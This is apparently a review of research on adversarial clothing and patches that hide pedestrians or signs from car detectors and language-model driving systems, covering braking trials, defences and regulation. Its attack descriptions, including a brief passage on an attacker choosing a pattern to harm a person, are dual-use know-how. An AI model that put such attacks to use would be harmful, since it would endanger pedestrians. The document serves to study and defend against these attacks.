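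The failures came in long runs. The team sampled one frame every half second, and on average the models gave unsafe advice in six to eight samples in a row, which is at least three seconds. At 30 km/h, a car covers about 25 metres in that time and needs only about 6 metres to stop under firm braking. At 20 frames per second, a tracker that drops an object after 40 missed frames would have dropped it after two seconds. If patterned clothing caused misses as persistent as these, probabilities that treat misses as independent would greatly understate the risk.

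The study counts unsafe recommendations but gives no collision rate, so it doesn't show how often the car would have hit the pedestrian. The attack weakened at less than 5 metres, too late to help at that speed. The detection figures come from a search for words such as "pedestrian", so a description that said there was no pedestrian might count as a detection. Even so, the best model, LeapVAD, mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames and gave unsafe advice in 68%, so it must have done both in at least 16%.

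Two more studies from 2026 measured the effect on the vehicle's path, and their results depend heavily on the model. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a single patch on several end-to-end planners, using recorded traffic. On one recording, the collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. These rates are all multiples of one twelfth, so each increase may amount to two extra collisions in 12 cases. GTRS-Dense, one of the planners that did worst on that recording, had a collision rate of at most 3.7% when averaged over all the recordings.

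The same study shows that a success rate can be irrelevant to safety. A patch with a random texture had a 100% success rate against one planner, but that planner's collision rate did not change.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that write out their reasoning, in tests where the car's errors affected what it saw next. The effect on safety varied with the model and the type of incident. In some cases the attack appeared to make driving safer, because changing an already unstable path can hide one failure while causing another. The size of the error in a planned path therefore predicted the car's behavior poorly.

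Unlike these attacks, the earlier *Driving into Danger* (2023) used clothing to cause a collision. It put a pattern on simulated pedestrians that made Transfuser, an end-to-end driving system, speed up and hit them. Transfuser uses LiDAR as well as a camera, but the extra sensor did not prevent the crash in this case. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues object that the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, faced the car and never moved, which kept the pattern large and in full view. They add that one standing pedestrian had no effect in their own tests, but the attack they tested was meant to produce a false stop sign at the roadside, so the result is weak evidence about an attack meant to make a car accelerate.

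Practitioners who test such systems have similar doubts about simulated scenarios. For *From Research to Practice* (2026), 21 practitioners at a large carmaker assessed 17 papers on testing end-to-end systems, including *Driving into Danger*. They considered most of the approaches relevant to their work but repeatedly asked how researchers check the quality of a simulation and whether its scenes represent real driving.

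The 2023 collision rates remain the most direct estimate from these simulations of how often a car would hit a pedestrian who crosses in front of it in a patterned shirt. However, the newest detector used was YOLOv5, and the early patterns hid few people from detectors released since then. Repeating the test with a current detector and a printed shirt could put the estimate well below 47% for a shirt already on sale. Including a pedestrian in ordinary clothes would show how much of the risk comes from the pattern.

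## Trials with real vehicles, and the risk to people who wear such clothing

No published trial seems to have had a dummy in adversarial clothing cross in front of a robotaxi or a production car with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. A carmaker may have run such a trial privately. The closest published tests each lack part of that set-up. One team drove towards a person wearing a computed pattern, but no automated system controlled the car. Another team tested cars on sale, but with altered traffic signs instead of people. Two American safety organisations tested emergency braking on dummies in reflective clothing, which has no computed pattern.

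### A person filmed from a slow car

Besides their tests on recorded driving pictures, Cao and colleagues tried their own pattern from a moving car. They printed it on an A4 sheet and fixed it to the chest of a person who stood still and faced the camera. The car approached from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h, a fast walking pace, while a phone inside it filmed. The team then ran detectors on the video. From about 4 metres until the car reached the person, YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector from 2020, missed the person in 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds. When the person held a blank sheet, the detector found them with a confidence above 0.9.

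Whether a car would have stopped depends on what the detector found between 20 metres and 4, which the paper does not report. At 7 km/h, the whole approach takes about ten seconds, or 300 frames. If the longest gap in detection was 69 frames, the detector must have found the person at least four times before that gap began, and it may have found them in almost every earlier frame.

With firm braking, a car travelling at 7 km/h stops in about 30 centimetres, so a car that had registered the person just before the gap could easily have stopped. But four isolated detections might not have been enough to register the person, because some trackers need several consecutive detections.

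At 40 km/h, an ordinary street speed, a car needs about 10 metres to stop under firm braking. It covers the last 4 metres in about a third of a second, so detection at that range comes too late for it to stop. The dangerous misses at this speed are those at 10 metres and beyond, where an A4 sheet looks less than half as wide as it does at 4 metres. Cao and colleagues concentrated on close range because they thought successful attacks from farther away were unlikely to cause significant safety risks, which is reasonable at 7 km/h but not at 40 km/h.

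The team also filmed three older patterns in the same way. The longest gap was 12 frames with the Leuven pattern, 9 with T-SEA and 5 with the third. In 12 frames, the car moved less than 80 centimetres. The paper gives one gap length per pattern and mentions no repeat runs, so the ranking could change if the test were repeated. Still, the older patterns had little effect even at close range, with the wearer standing still and facing the camera.

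### Altered traffic signs and cars on sale

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. The team borrowed or rented four cars that recognise traffic signs and display them to the driver. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they used out of the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. All four were from the 2023 or 2024 model years.

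The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign, each of which had already worked on software it was not computed for. They computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six versions for each type of sign. They then drove towards the signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times per version, on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

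| Car | Sign | Plain sign displayed | Attack versions that hid the sign | Car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, both in all three runs. In the original papers, the three attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% on unfamiliar software. Those rates also poorly predicted which attack would work on a car. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed every time, while one with a rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

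An attack that works a third of the time would fail all three runs about 30% of the time, so a single zero in the table proves little. But 84 of the 90 runs with altered signs failed, which is strong evidence that these attacks seldom work on these cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four of them.

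To find out why so many attacks failed, the team showed a plain sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign after 60 seconds and discarded the detection only once they had passed. An attack on such a car has to hide the sign during the whole approach, because one second of visibility is enough for the car to store it. When the team accounted for this memory, the success rates of some published attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

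Memory cannot fully explain these results, because all six versions failed on Car 1, which had no such memory, and two still hid the stop sign from Car 2, which did. Many of the failures are probably due to differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones.

This kind of memory would not protect pedestrians, because they do not stay in one place as signs do. Cars have to follow people with ordinary tracking, which, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues, typically retains an object for less than three seconds. The low success rate on unfamiliar software is more relevant to clothing. There is little reason to expect patterns on clothing to do better, because a shirt, unlike a sign, folds and turns away from the camera.

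### Reflective clothing and emergency braking

The best evidence that clothing can affect a real car's automatic braking comes from tests that involved no attack. Kidd and Spivey (2025) report these tests, done at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They drove three small 2023-model SUVs at night at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult dummy on a pedestrian crossing. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

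The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of 55 trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 trials. These figures include every contact, even when the car had already slowed a great deal. The table shows the average reduction in speed before impact with low-beam headlights, as reported in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A reduction of 100% means that the car stopped in time.

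| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
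| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 20 lux, the lighting that US federal guidance recommends for crossings, the Mazda slowed by an average of 84% for a dummy in black clothes. It did not slow at all when the same clothes had reflective strips. The strips follow the joints because that helps human drivers recognise the movement of a walking person. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the braking systems detected separate pieces instead of a human form, but they did not test this explanation. Each average comes from at most six runs, three from each side of the road.

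Road workers usually wear reflective strips on fluorescent orange or yellow, not on black. The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested that kind of clothing. Each of four cars drove at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing at walking pace, by day and on an unlit track at night. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. The table shows in how many of five runs each car avoided the dummy.

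| Car | Day, ordinary | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Across the four cars, high-visibility clothing made almost no difference at night. The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothes and in 13 of 20 when it wore high-visibility clothes. The Accord, however, braked in three of five night runs with ordinary clothes, but did not brake or give a warning in any of the five with high-visibility clothes. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance. It is more believable because the CR-V, another Honda, also failed to slow for either kind of reflective clothing in the IIHS tests.

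Clothing can therefore stop some cars from braking for a person even when it was not designed to. The practitioners in *From Research to Practice* had seen similar failures in development, where the colour of clothing caused software to miss all or part of a pedestrian, for instance when the person blended into the background. They gave no figures, but because of these failures they found *Driving into Danger*, the simulation in which patterned clothing led a car to hit a pedestrian, highly relevant.

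A printed pattern would not necessarily have the same effect as reflective strips. The strips send the headlights' beam back towards the car and can look extremely bright to its camera, while a print reflects light as ordinary cloth does. In AAA's tests, the high-visibility clothing did not reduce performance by day, when a camera would see a print best.

### Whether the pattern works on the car's detector

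Clothing can contribute to a collision only if, during the same approach, the pattern keeps the car's detector from recognizing the wearer until it is too late to brake, any other sensors miss the person, and the driver, if there is one, fails to react. Researchers have measured some of these failures on different systems, but no published test covers all of them on one vehicle.

Nobody has published a measurement of how well adversarial clothing works on the person detector in a production car. The closest evidence comes from the altered signs, which rarely worked. Tests on public detectors also suggest that an old pattern will usually fail on software it was not computed for. Cao and colleagues pasted several patterns computed for YOLOv2 onto people in pictures from eight datasets, seven of them from driving, and counted the pictures in which YOLOv5 missed at least one person completely.

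| Pattern | Pictures with a completely missed person |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 22.1% |
| Leuven board | 25.2% |
| Repeating texture by Hu and colleagues | 28.1% |
| T-shirt by Xu and colleagues | 30.5% |
| New pattern by Cao and colleagues | 35.7% |

The Leuven pattern did only three percentage points better than random noise, and the T-shirt pattern about eight. Most of the misses with these patterns would probably have happened with any busy print of the same size. Other re-tests have found that patterns can do much better against detectors closely related to the one they were computed for, so the wearer could be at greater risk if a car uses such a detector.

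A direct test would not be difficult, because AAA already has a suitable track, a moving dummy and a set procedure. It would mainly have to change the dummy's clothes. It would also have to test the dummy in a random print of the same colours, to separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of brightly patterned clothing in general.

### Whether it lasts through the braking distance

In AAA's daylight tests with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Accord, Camry and Malibu warned the driver 17 to 23 metres from the dummy and began to brake at 9 to 13 metres. At night, the Accord avoided the dummy when it began to brake about 9 or 10 metres away, but hit it at 17.5 km/h when it began at 6 metres. At 40 km/h, a pattern would therefore have to hide the wearer until the car was less than about 9 metres away to cause a collision. To prevent the warning too, it would have to start hiding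 the wearer when the car was more than 20 metres away.

The filmed trial reported a long gap only within 4 metres. Earlier tests of other patterns gave ranges from a few metres to about 30, but none used a production car's camera.

Viewing angle also limits the risk. People crossing the road in front of a car are mostly side-on to it, as the dummies were in both sets of braking tests, but the person in the filmed trial faced the camera. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* reports that its clothing worked less well from the side than from the front or back. Hu and colleagues' T-shirt had the same weakness. A print on the chest is most visible to a car when the wearer walks towards it along the road or stands facing it.

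### Whether the other sensors also miss the person

Emergency braking systems differ in the sensors they use to detect people. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes tests of eight small SUVs, including some that relied on one camera, two cameras, a camera and radar, or radar alone. Printed colours should not affect a system that uses only radar. If they cause a system with a single camera to miss a person, there is no second sensor to correct the error.

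A second sensor does not guarantee that the car will brake, though. Two of the three cars in Kidd and Spivey's study had radar as well as cameras. Only the Forester performed well, so at least one of the other two cars, which hit the dummy in most trials, must have had radar. Kidd and Spivey do not explain how the cars combined the signals. Some systems may brake for a pedestrian only after the camera has recognised one, in which case a radar echo alone would not help.

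Special materials, such as the insulating squares in the thermal study and the metal film used by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, can also deceive thermal cameras. Outdoors, the computed arrangement of squares hid its wearers in 77% of cases, compared with 23% for a random arrangement and 8% for ordinary clothes. An ordinary printed shirt contains neither material, so these results provide little evidence about its wearer's risk. The tests also did not include a car's radar or LiDAR.

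### Whether the driver fails to react

In most cars, a driver is still watching the road. Emergency braking matters when that driver does not react in time, so a person wearing such clothing is in danger only if both the driver and the software fail. The braking tests deliberately excluded braking by the driver. AAA's test driver released the accelerator within half a second of a warning but never touched the brake.

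No study has measured whether drivers react differently to people in adversarial clothing. A loud print might well be easier to see by day than a dark coat. But a pattern that hides the wearer from the detector would also prevent the collision warning that could make a distracted driver look up. With the Camry and the Tesla, that warning usually came about two seconds before the predicted collision.

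Kidd told Streetsblog (2025) that governments should continue to advise pedestrians to wear reflective clothing, even though the strips had not helped the braking systems. The advice makes sense as long as human drivers do most of the braking, because such clothing helps them see pedestrians. A robotaxi has no driver to correct its software's errors. It may have more sensors than an ordinary car, but without a published trial, nobody outside the companies can say how those sensors would respond to a patterned shirt.

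### How much protection a wearer could lose

For cars with a human driver, crash statistics give a rough upper limit on the added risk. According to IIHS, emergency braking that detects pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27%. If cars without it would hit 100 people, the same cars with it would hit 73. If everybody wore a pattern that always defeated these systems, and drivers behaved as before, the cars would hit 100 people again, an increase of 27 crashes, or 37%.

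No known pattern comes close to that. If a pattern made the braking fail in one out of ten crashes that braking would otherwise have prevented, the number would rise from 73 to 75.7, or just under 4%. The true increase for a shirt on sale could be smaller, or even zero, but it depends on a transfer rate that nobody has measured on production cars.

An adversarial pattern puts its wearer at less added risk at night, because emergency braking protects pedestrians less in the dark. IIHS found that emergency braking had a negligible effect on crash risk on dark roads, and nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness. As braking systems improve, the pattern could take away more protection. In 2019, the four models that AAA tested at night hit the dummy in all 16 runs, while the 2024 and 2025 versions avoided it in 12 of 20.

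This limit does not apply to driverless cars, where the software does all the braking. If a pattern reliably hid its wearer from every sensor on such a car, the wearer would lose all the protection of pedestrian detection, rather than just what emergency braking adds to a driver's own reactions.

### Wearers, attackers and people who do not know

People who wear a pattern to avoid surveillance take on the traffic risk themselves, usually without intending to. They chose the pattern to evade security cameras, so any effect on a car's person detector is accidental. They also know what they are wearing and can cover it with a coat before walking along a busy road.

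An attacker who wanted to harm someone could choose a pattern for a particular car. The simulations with the highest collision rates resemble this case more than that of someone who buys the clothing for privacy. But even if the victim wore the clothing, the attacker could not control which car came along, which way the victim turned or whether the driver was paying attention. The victim would have no reason to take extra care. None of the trials with real vehicles tested this kind of attack.

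A friend who borrows a patterned hoodie, or a child who is given one, may not know that the pattern is meant to confuse cameras. The pattern is no more likely to work against a car's person detector than it was when the original buyer wore it.

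## Defences and safety rules

Whether a patterned shirt endangers its wearer in traffic depends largely on the car's person detector, which manufacturers can make harder to fool. Most published defences work well against patterns made before the defence existed. Adaptive attacks are a stricter test because the attacker knows the defence and computes a new pattern to beat it. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes the resulting contest between attackers and defenders as a cat-and-mouse game.

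Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* how much an attacker can gain from knowing the defence. They had shirts and trousers made with computed patterns and filmed two actors wearing them while turning in a circle, four metres from the camera. One of the defended detectors missed the actors in only 5% of frames when the pattern was computed for the undefended version, but in 77% when it was computed for the defended detector itself.

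The team also computed one set of clothes against three versions of the detector, two of them defended. This set hid its wearers from each of the nine defended detectors in at least 65% of frames, including the seven whose defences were not used in the computation. The percentages are all multiples of 1/128, so each probably rests on 128 frames of the same two people. The filmed test did not include ordinary clothes for comparison.

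### Training on patched images

The defence in that example was adversarial training, which shows the detector manipulated pictures while it is still learning. In mathematical form, the computer looks for

θ̂ = the settings θ that minimise  E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is the correct set of boxes, f is the detector and L measures its error. The inner step finds the change δ that most increases the error, and the outer step adjusts the detector to reduce the error on the changed picture.

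Until recently, researchers who trained detectors this way mostly used faint changes spread over the whole picture, which an attacker cannot print on a shirt. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines these changes with visible patches. It places the patches on objects at random and keeps the parts of each patch that do the most harm.

Patches alone were not enough. Li and colleagues tested the detector Faster R-CNN with an adaptive version of the repeating texture by Hu and colleagues. After training on patches only, its average precision for people was 1.6%. Adding the faint noise raised it to 24.9%, and selecting the most harmful parts of each patch raised it to about 60%. (The paper's tables give both 60.2% and 63.3%.)

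The method adds no computing time once the detector is in use, and it lowered average precision on the ordinary Inria photographs only from 96.2% to 95.4%. But the benefit varies between detectors. On FCOS, average precision against the Leuven pattern rose only from 53.9% to 58.0%. Training with faint noise alone had lowered it to 29.9%. On DN-DETR, a transformer, the trained detector reached only 16.8% against the repeating texture. Li and colleagues did not include a detector from the YOLO family, which many cameras use.

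They also ran the trained Faster R-CNN on four videos of people in printed clothes. They report that it found the wearers in most frames but give no detection rate. The clothes were older than the defence, so this was not an adaptive attack.

### Finding the pattern and covering it

Other defences search the picture for a suspicious area and paint over or blur it before the detector runs. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine such methods against 94 kinds of patch on 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors had an average precision of 30.7% for people carrying a patch. The best three methods, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%, and the weakest to 56%.

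Those scores come from tests with patches computed without taking the defence into account. In separate tests with patches adapted to each defence, PAD remained fairly robust, while SAC, a simpler patch finder, was easy to bypass. But PAD needs about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for a moving car.

PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and cover them when Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches at distances up to nine metres. In a car, such a false alarm could hide a pedestrian from the detector.

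Patch finders have trouble with patterns unlike those they were trained on. Against the T-shirt pattern by Xu and colleagues, which it had not seen in training, NAPGuard left an average precision of 50%. Retraining it on the larger collection, which also lacked that pattern, raised this to 71%. Huang and colleagues ran NAPGuard on 525 real-world pictures of their own 2026 pattern, and it flagged one picture.

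Clothing that covers the whole body is even harder to defend against. In the filmed test by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, detectors with SAC or NAPGuard missed the actors exactly as often as the undefended detector for all four sets of clothes, probably because neither defence altered any frame in a way that affected detection.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, looked for a property that both patches and patterned clothes share, which is strong contrast at several scales. For two neighbouring pixels with brightness a and b, their method computes

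average = (a + b)/√2,  difference = (a − b)/√2

On a loud print, the values might be 0.9 and 0.2, and their difference divided by √2 is 0.49. On a plain jacket, values of 0.50 and 0.47 give 0.02. The computer repeats the calculation on the averages to find coarser contrasts, then blurs every area where the results exceed a threshold.

Blurring an ordinary flowery shirt does little harm, because a detector can recognise a person without the print. At coarse scales, though, the method can misclassify the outline of a small, distant figure as a pattern and blur the whole person. To avoid this, it runs the detector on four versions of each picture, blurred to different degrees, and merges the results, which takes roughly four times the computation for detection.

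An attacker who knows the defence can choose a low-contrast pattern. With an ordinarily trained detector, this lowered average precision against the Leuven type of patch to 58.8%. But such a pattern changes each pixel only slightly, and adversarial training with faint changes protects against that. With both defences together, the lowest average precision under three adaptive attacks was 88.0%.

The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people when the attacker knows the defence. Li and colleagues measured the first four rows, and Zhang, Chang and colleagues measured the last. The rows are reasonably comparable because both teams also tested the older adversarial training and got nearly the same scores.

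| Defence | No pattern | Leuven method | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Training with faint changes | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| Blurring plus training with faint changes | 96.1% | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

Even with the best defence, a detector is far worse at finding people in clothes with computed patterns than in ordinary clothes. All these tests were digital, and printed patterns are usually less effective, so the scores may understate how well the defended detectors would work on a real street. Xiaolin Hu was a senior researcher on both defences in the bottom rows and on the study that introduced the repeating texture. Independent teams might find attacks that this group did not think of.

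The loss of accuracy was much greater for a YOLO detector. After Zhang, Chang and colleagues gave YOLOv8 adversarial training and a different internal network, its average precision on ordinary pictures was 66%, compared with 94% to 96% for the other two detectors. A carmaker would be very unlikely to accept that loss to guard against shirts with adversarial patches, which are rare.

Speed is another obstacle. *PatchBlock* (2026), a defence for small onboard computers, reports running times between 0.33 and 1.38 seconds on pedestrian pictures and calls them feasible for real-time use. If those are times per picture, a car at 40 km/h travels about 4 to 15 metres before the detector starts, compared with the roughly 10 metres it needs to stop under firm braking.

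### Guarantees for small patches

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a given size can change a particular result, whatever its pattern. Knowing the method does not help an attacker whose patch stays within the assumed limits.

ObjectSeeker does this for hiding attacks. It covers everything on one side of a line across the picture, runs the detector on the rest and repeats this for many lines. If the patch is completely covered in one version, it cannot affect the boxes in that version. A person detected in that version counts as found. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), ObjectSeeker raised the share of objects with a guarantee by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier methods and lowered performance on clean pictures by about 1%.

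In practice, ObjectSeeker stops fewer of the known attacks than the better patch finders do. Zheng and colleagues tested YOLOv3 on pictures with one T-SEA patch each and measured an average precision of 32% without a defence, 69% with ObjectSeeker and 87% with NutNet. ObjectSeeker's computing time also grows very quickly with the number of patches it has to allow for.

The most recent results are for traffic signs and come from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). It improved PatchCleanser, an older defence that covers parts of the picture in turn and compares the classifier's answers. The original guaranteed the right answer for 2% to 5% of test pictures against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. Training the classifiers on partly covered signs raised that share to 53.5% for one network and 60.0% for another. Accuracy on clean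 pictures fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

Each picture needs 666 runs of the classifier. Even at a thousandth of a second per run, that takes two-thirds of a second for a single sign.

For clothing, the size of the pattern is the bigger problem. A detector can still recognise a pedestrian when the defence masks a small badge on her chest. If the pattern covers her shirt and trousers, any mask large enough to remove it also hides most of her body, leaving the detector little to recognise.

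### Checking frames and cameras against each other

A car can treat a tenth-of-a-second gap in detecting a pedestrian as suspicious, because pedestrians do not vanish and reappear that quickly. Trackers already bridge short gaps. *AD²* (2026) also trains a network to recognise attacks by comparing images from three overlapping cameras over two successive frames. A pattern that fools one camera but not its neighbour, or works in one frame but not the next, produces contradictory results.

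Consistency checks work best against patterns that fool the detector only some of the time. Huang and colleagues tested Sparse4D-v3, a driving detector that combines several cameras and frames. It filtered out the effect of older patterns, which varied from frame to frame, but not the effect of their own. They explain that their pattern suppresses the person from every camera's viewpoint, so the detector never starts to follow the person. Wang and colleagues likewise designed MotionPatch to prevent the brief detections between misses that a consistency check is meant to catch.

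Fernandez and colleagues conclude that filtering over time is ineffective for language-model driving systems, because the failures in their simulations lasted several seconds. This reasoning holds for filters that bridge short gaps, but it applies less to comparisons between cameras, because a patch may face one camera and be at an angle to another.

False alarms limit how sensitive such a check can be. People often disappear behind parked vans, and a car that braked every time would endanger the traffic behind it.

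### What other sensors add

The printed colours that can fool a camera-based detector hardly affect LiDAR or radar. LiDAR measures distance by timing the echo of an infrared pulse. The echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away arrives after about 133 billionths of a second. Ink on her shirt may make the echo somewhat stronger or weaker, but it doesn't change the arrival time. Radar uses waves several millimetres long, which largely pass through thin cloth and reflect from the body.

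The car's software still has to identify what produced a radar echo. A pedestrian gives a weaker echo than a car, and streets are full of posts, bins and railings that also reflect radar. To avoid braking for these, a system may use radar only to measure the distance to objects the camera has already recognised. It would then ignore a valid echo from a person the camera has missed. If one network merges all the sensor data, it may have learned to give more weight to the camera data, and an adversarial pattern can exploit that.

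The little evidence on such failures is consistent. In simulation, Transfuser hit pedestrians in patterned clothing despite its LiDAR, while the visible-thermal clothing by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues rarely fooled detectors that processed the visible and thermal images separately. Keeping each sensor's detections separate therefore seems to help, at least until an attacker designs an attack for that setup too.

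Some cars have few other sensors to rely on if a patch fools their cameras' person detector. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* names Tesla's Autopilot and Subaru's EyeSight as systems that rely mainly on cameras. Such systems can still brake well for people, and the Subaru Forester, which uses EyeSight, did best by far in the IIHS night tests. EyeSight's two side-by-side cameras can measure distance from the difference between their images, which might reveal an obstacle that the detector has failed to recognise.

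### Safeguards in a driver-assistance system

The same 2025 study, by Chen, Xiao and colleagues, gives the clearest measurements of how much an independent sensor helps. They ran OpenPilot, which drivers can add to more than 300 car models, in a simulator. The simulated car travelled at 50 mph and caught up with slower traffic in six situations, such as a sudden stop or another car cutting in.

The team studied two attacks. A patch on the back of the car ahead makes that car seem farther away, and a patch on the road makes OpenPilot steer off course. To simulate these attacks, the researchers changed OpenPilot's estimates by amounts that earlier studies had reported for such patches, without adding any patch to the simulated pictures. Neither attack targeted pedestrians.

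Without safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

| Safeguard | Patch on the car ahead | Patch on the road | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Emergency braking with the misled camera data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
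| Driver and limits on commands | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, limits and independent braking | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

Emergency braking that used the same data the patch had corrupted prevented about a fifth of the accidents caused by the patch on the car ahead. With correct data from another sensor, it prevented them all. The second result is a best case, because the simulated sensor was never wrong. It also does not apply to pedestrians, who are harder for radar to detect than cars.

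In the study, the simulated driver reacted 2.5 seconds after a collision or lane warning, or after a visible danger such as too short a gap. The study did not score warnings separately. When Chen and colleagues shortened the reaction time to one second, the driver alone prevented 53% of accidents from the patch on the car ahead and 78% from the patch on the road. Real drivers who have stopped paying attention may take longer to react than any of the times tested.

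Adding safeguards sometimes led to more accidents. With both attacks at once, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding command limits, which cap how hard the car may brake or accelerate, lowered this to 38%, and then adding independent emergency braking raised it to 52%. The researchers blame emergency braking for overriding the driver, but their own results suggest that the limits caused the drop.

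OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, ten of them when the car ahead stopped suddenly. Therefore, some of the accidents in the attacked runs would probably have happened anyway.

### What the rules require

In the United States, nearly all new cars have automatic emergency braking, but no binding standard for it is in effect yet. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The federal standard FMVSS 127, issued in 2024, is stricter and includes tests with pedestrian dummies. It requires the braking to respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph, according to Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026).

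Large manufacturers have to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the road safety agency NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The proposal was still open for comment in early December, so the 2029 date remained in force. NHTSA argues that 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which Perez quotes, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

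FMVSS 127 specifies standard dummies in plain clothing and requires no test with a computed pattern. The proposal would add a check that the braking system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver. That check would probably not help against a patterned shirt, because a detector that misses the wearer is otherwise working normally. NHTSA is also asking for data on unnecessary braking. This is relevant to defences because a car that brakes for every suspicious pattern would brake unnecessarily more often.

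UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to assess the risks to each type of vehicle, take countermeasures and test them. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, while the United States does not use the UN system of vehicle approval. The regulation's list of threats mostly covers communications, software updates and stored data. An approval authority could ask a manufacturer about manipulated camera images, but the regulation does not require a test with patterned clothing.

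The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three that mentions adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't set a pass mark or require a particular test.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act has little direct force for cars, because the Act as adopted in 2024 leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval rules and exempts them from most of its own requirements, including Article 15. The European Commission only has to take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

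An amendment has also postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the planned standards, on quality management.

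The listed uses include remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Article 15 will therefore require some surveillance systems to be protected against adversarial patterns, but it will not directly require this of cars.

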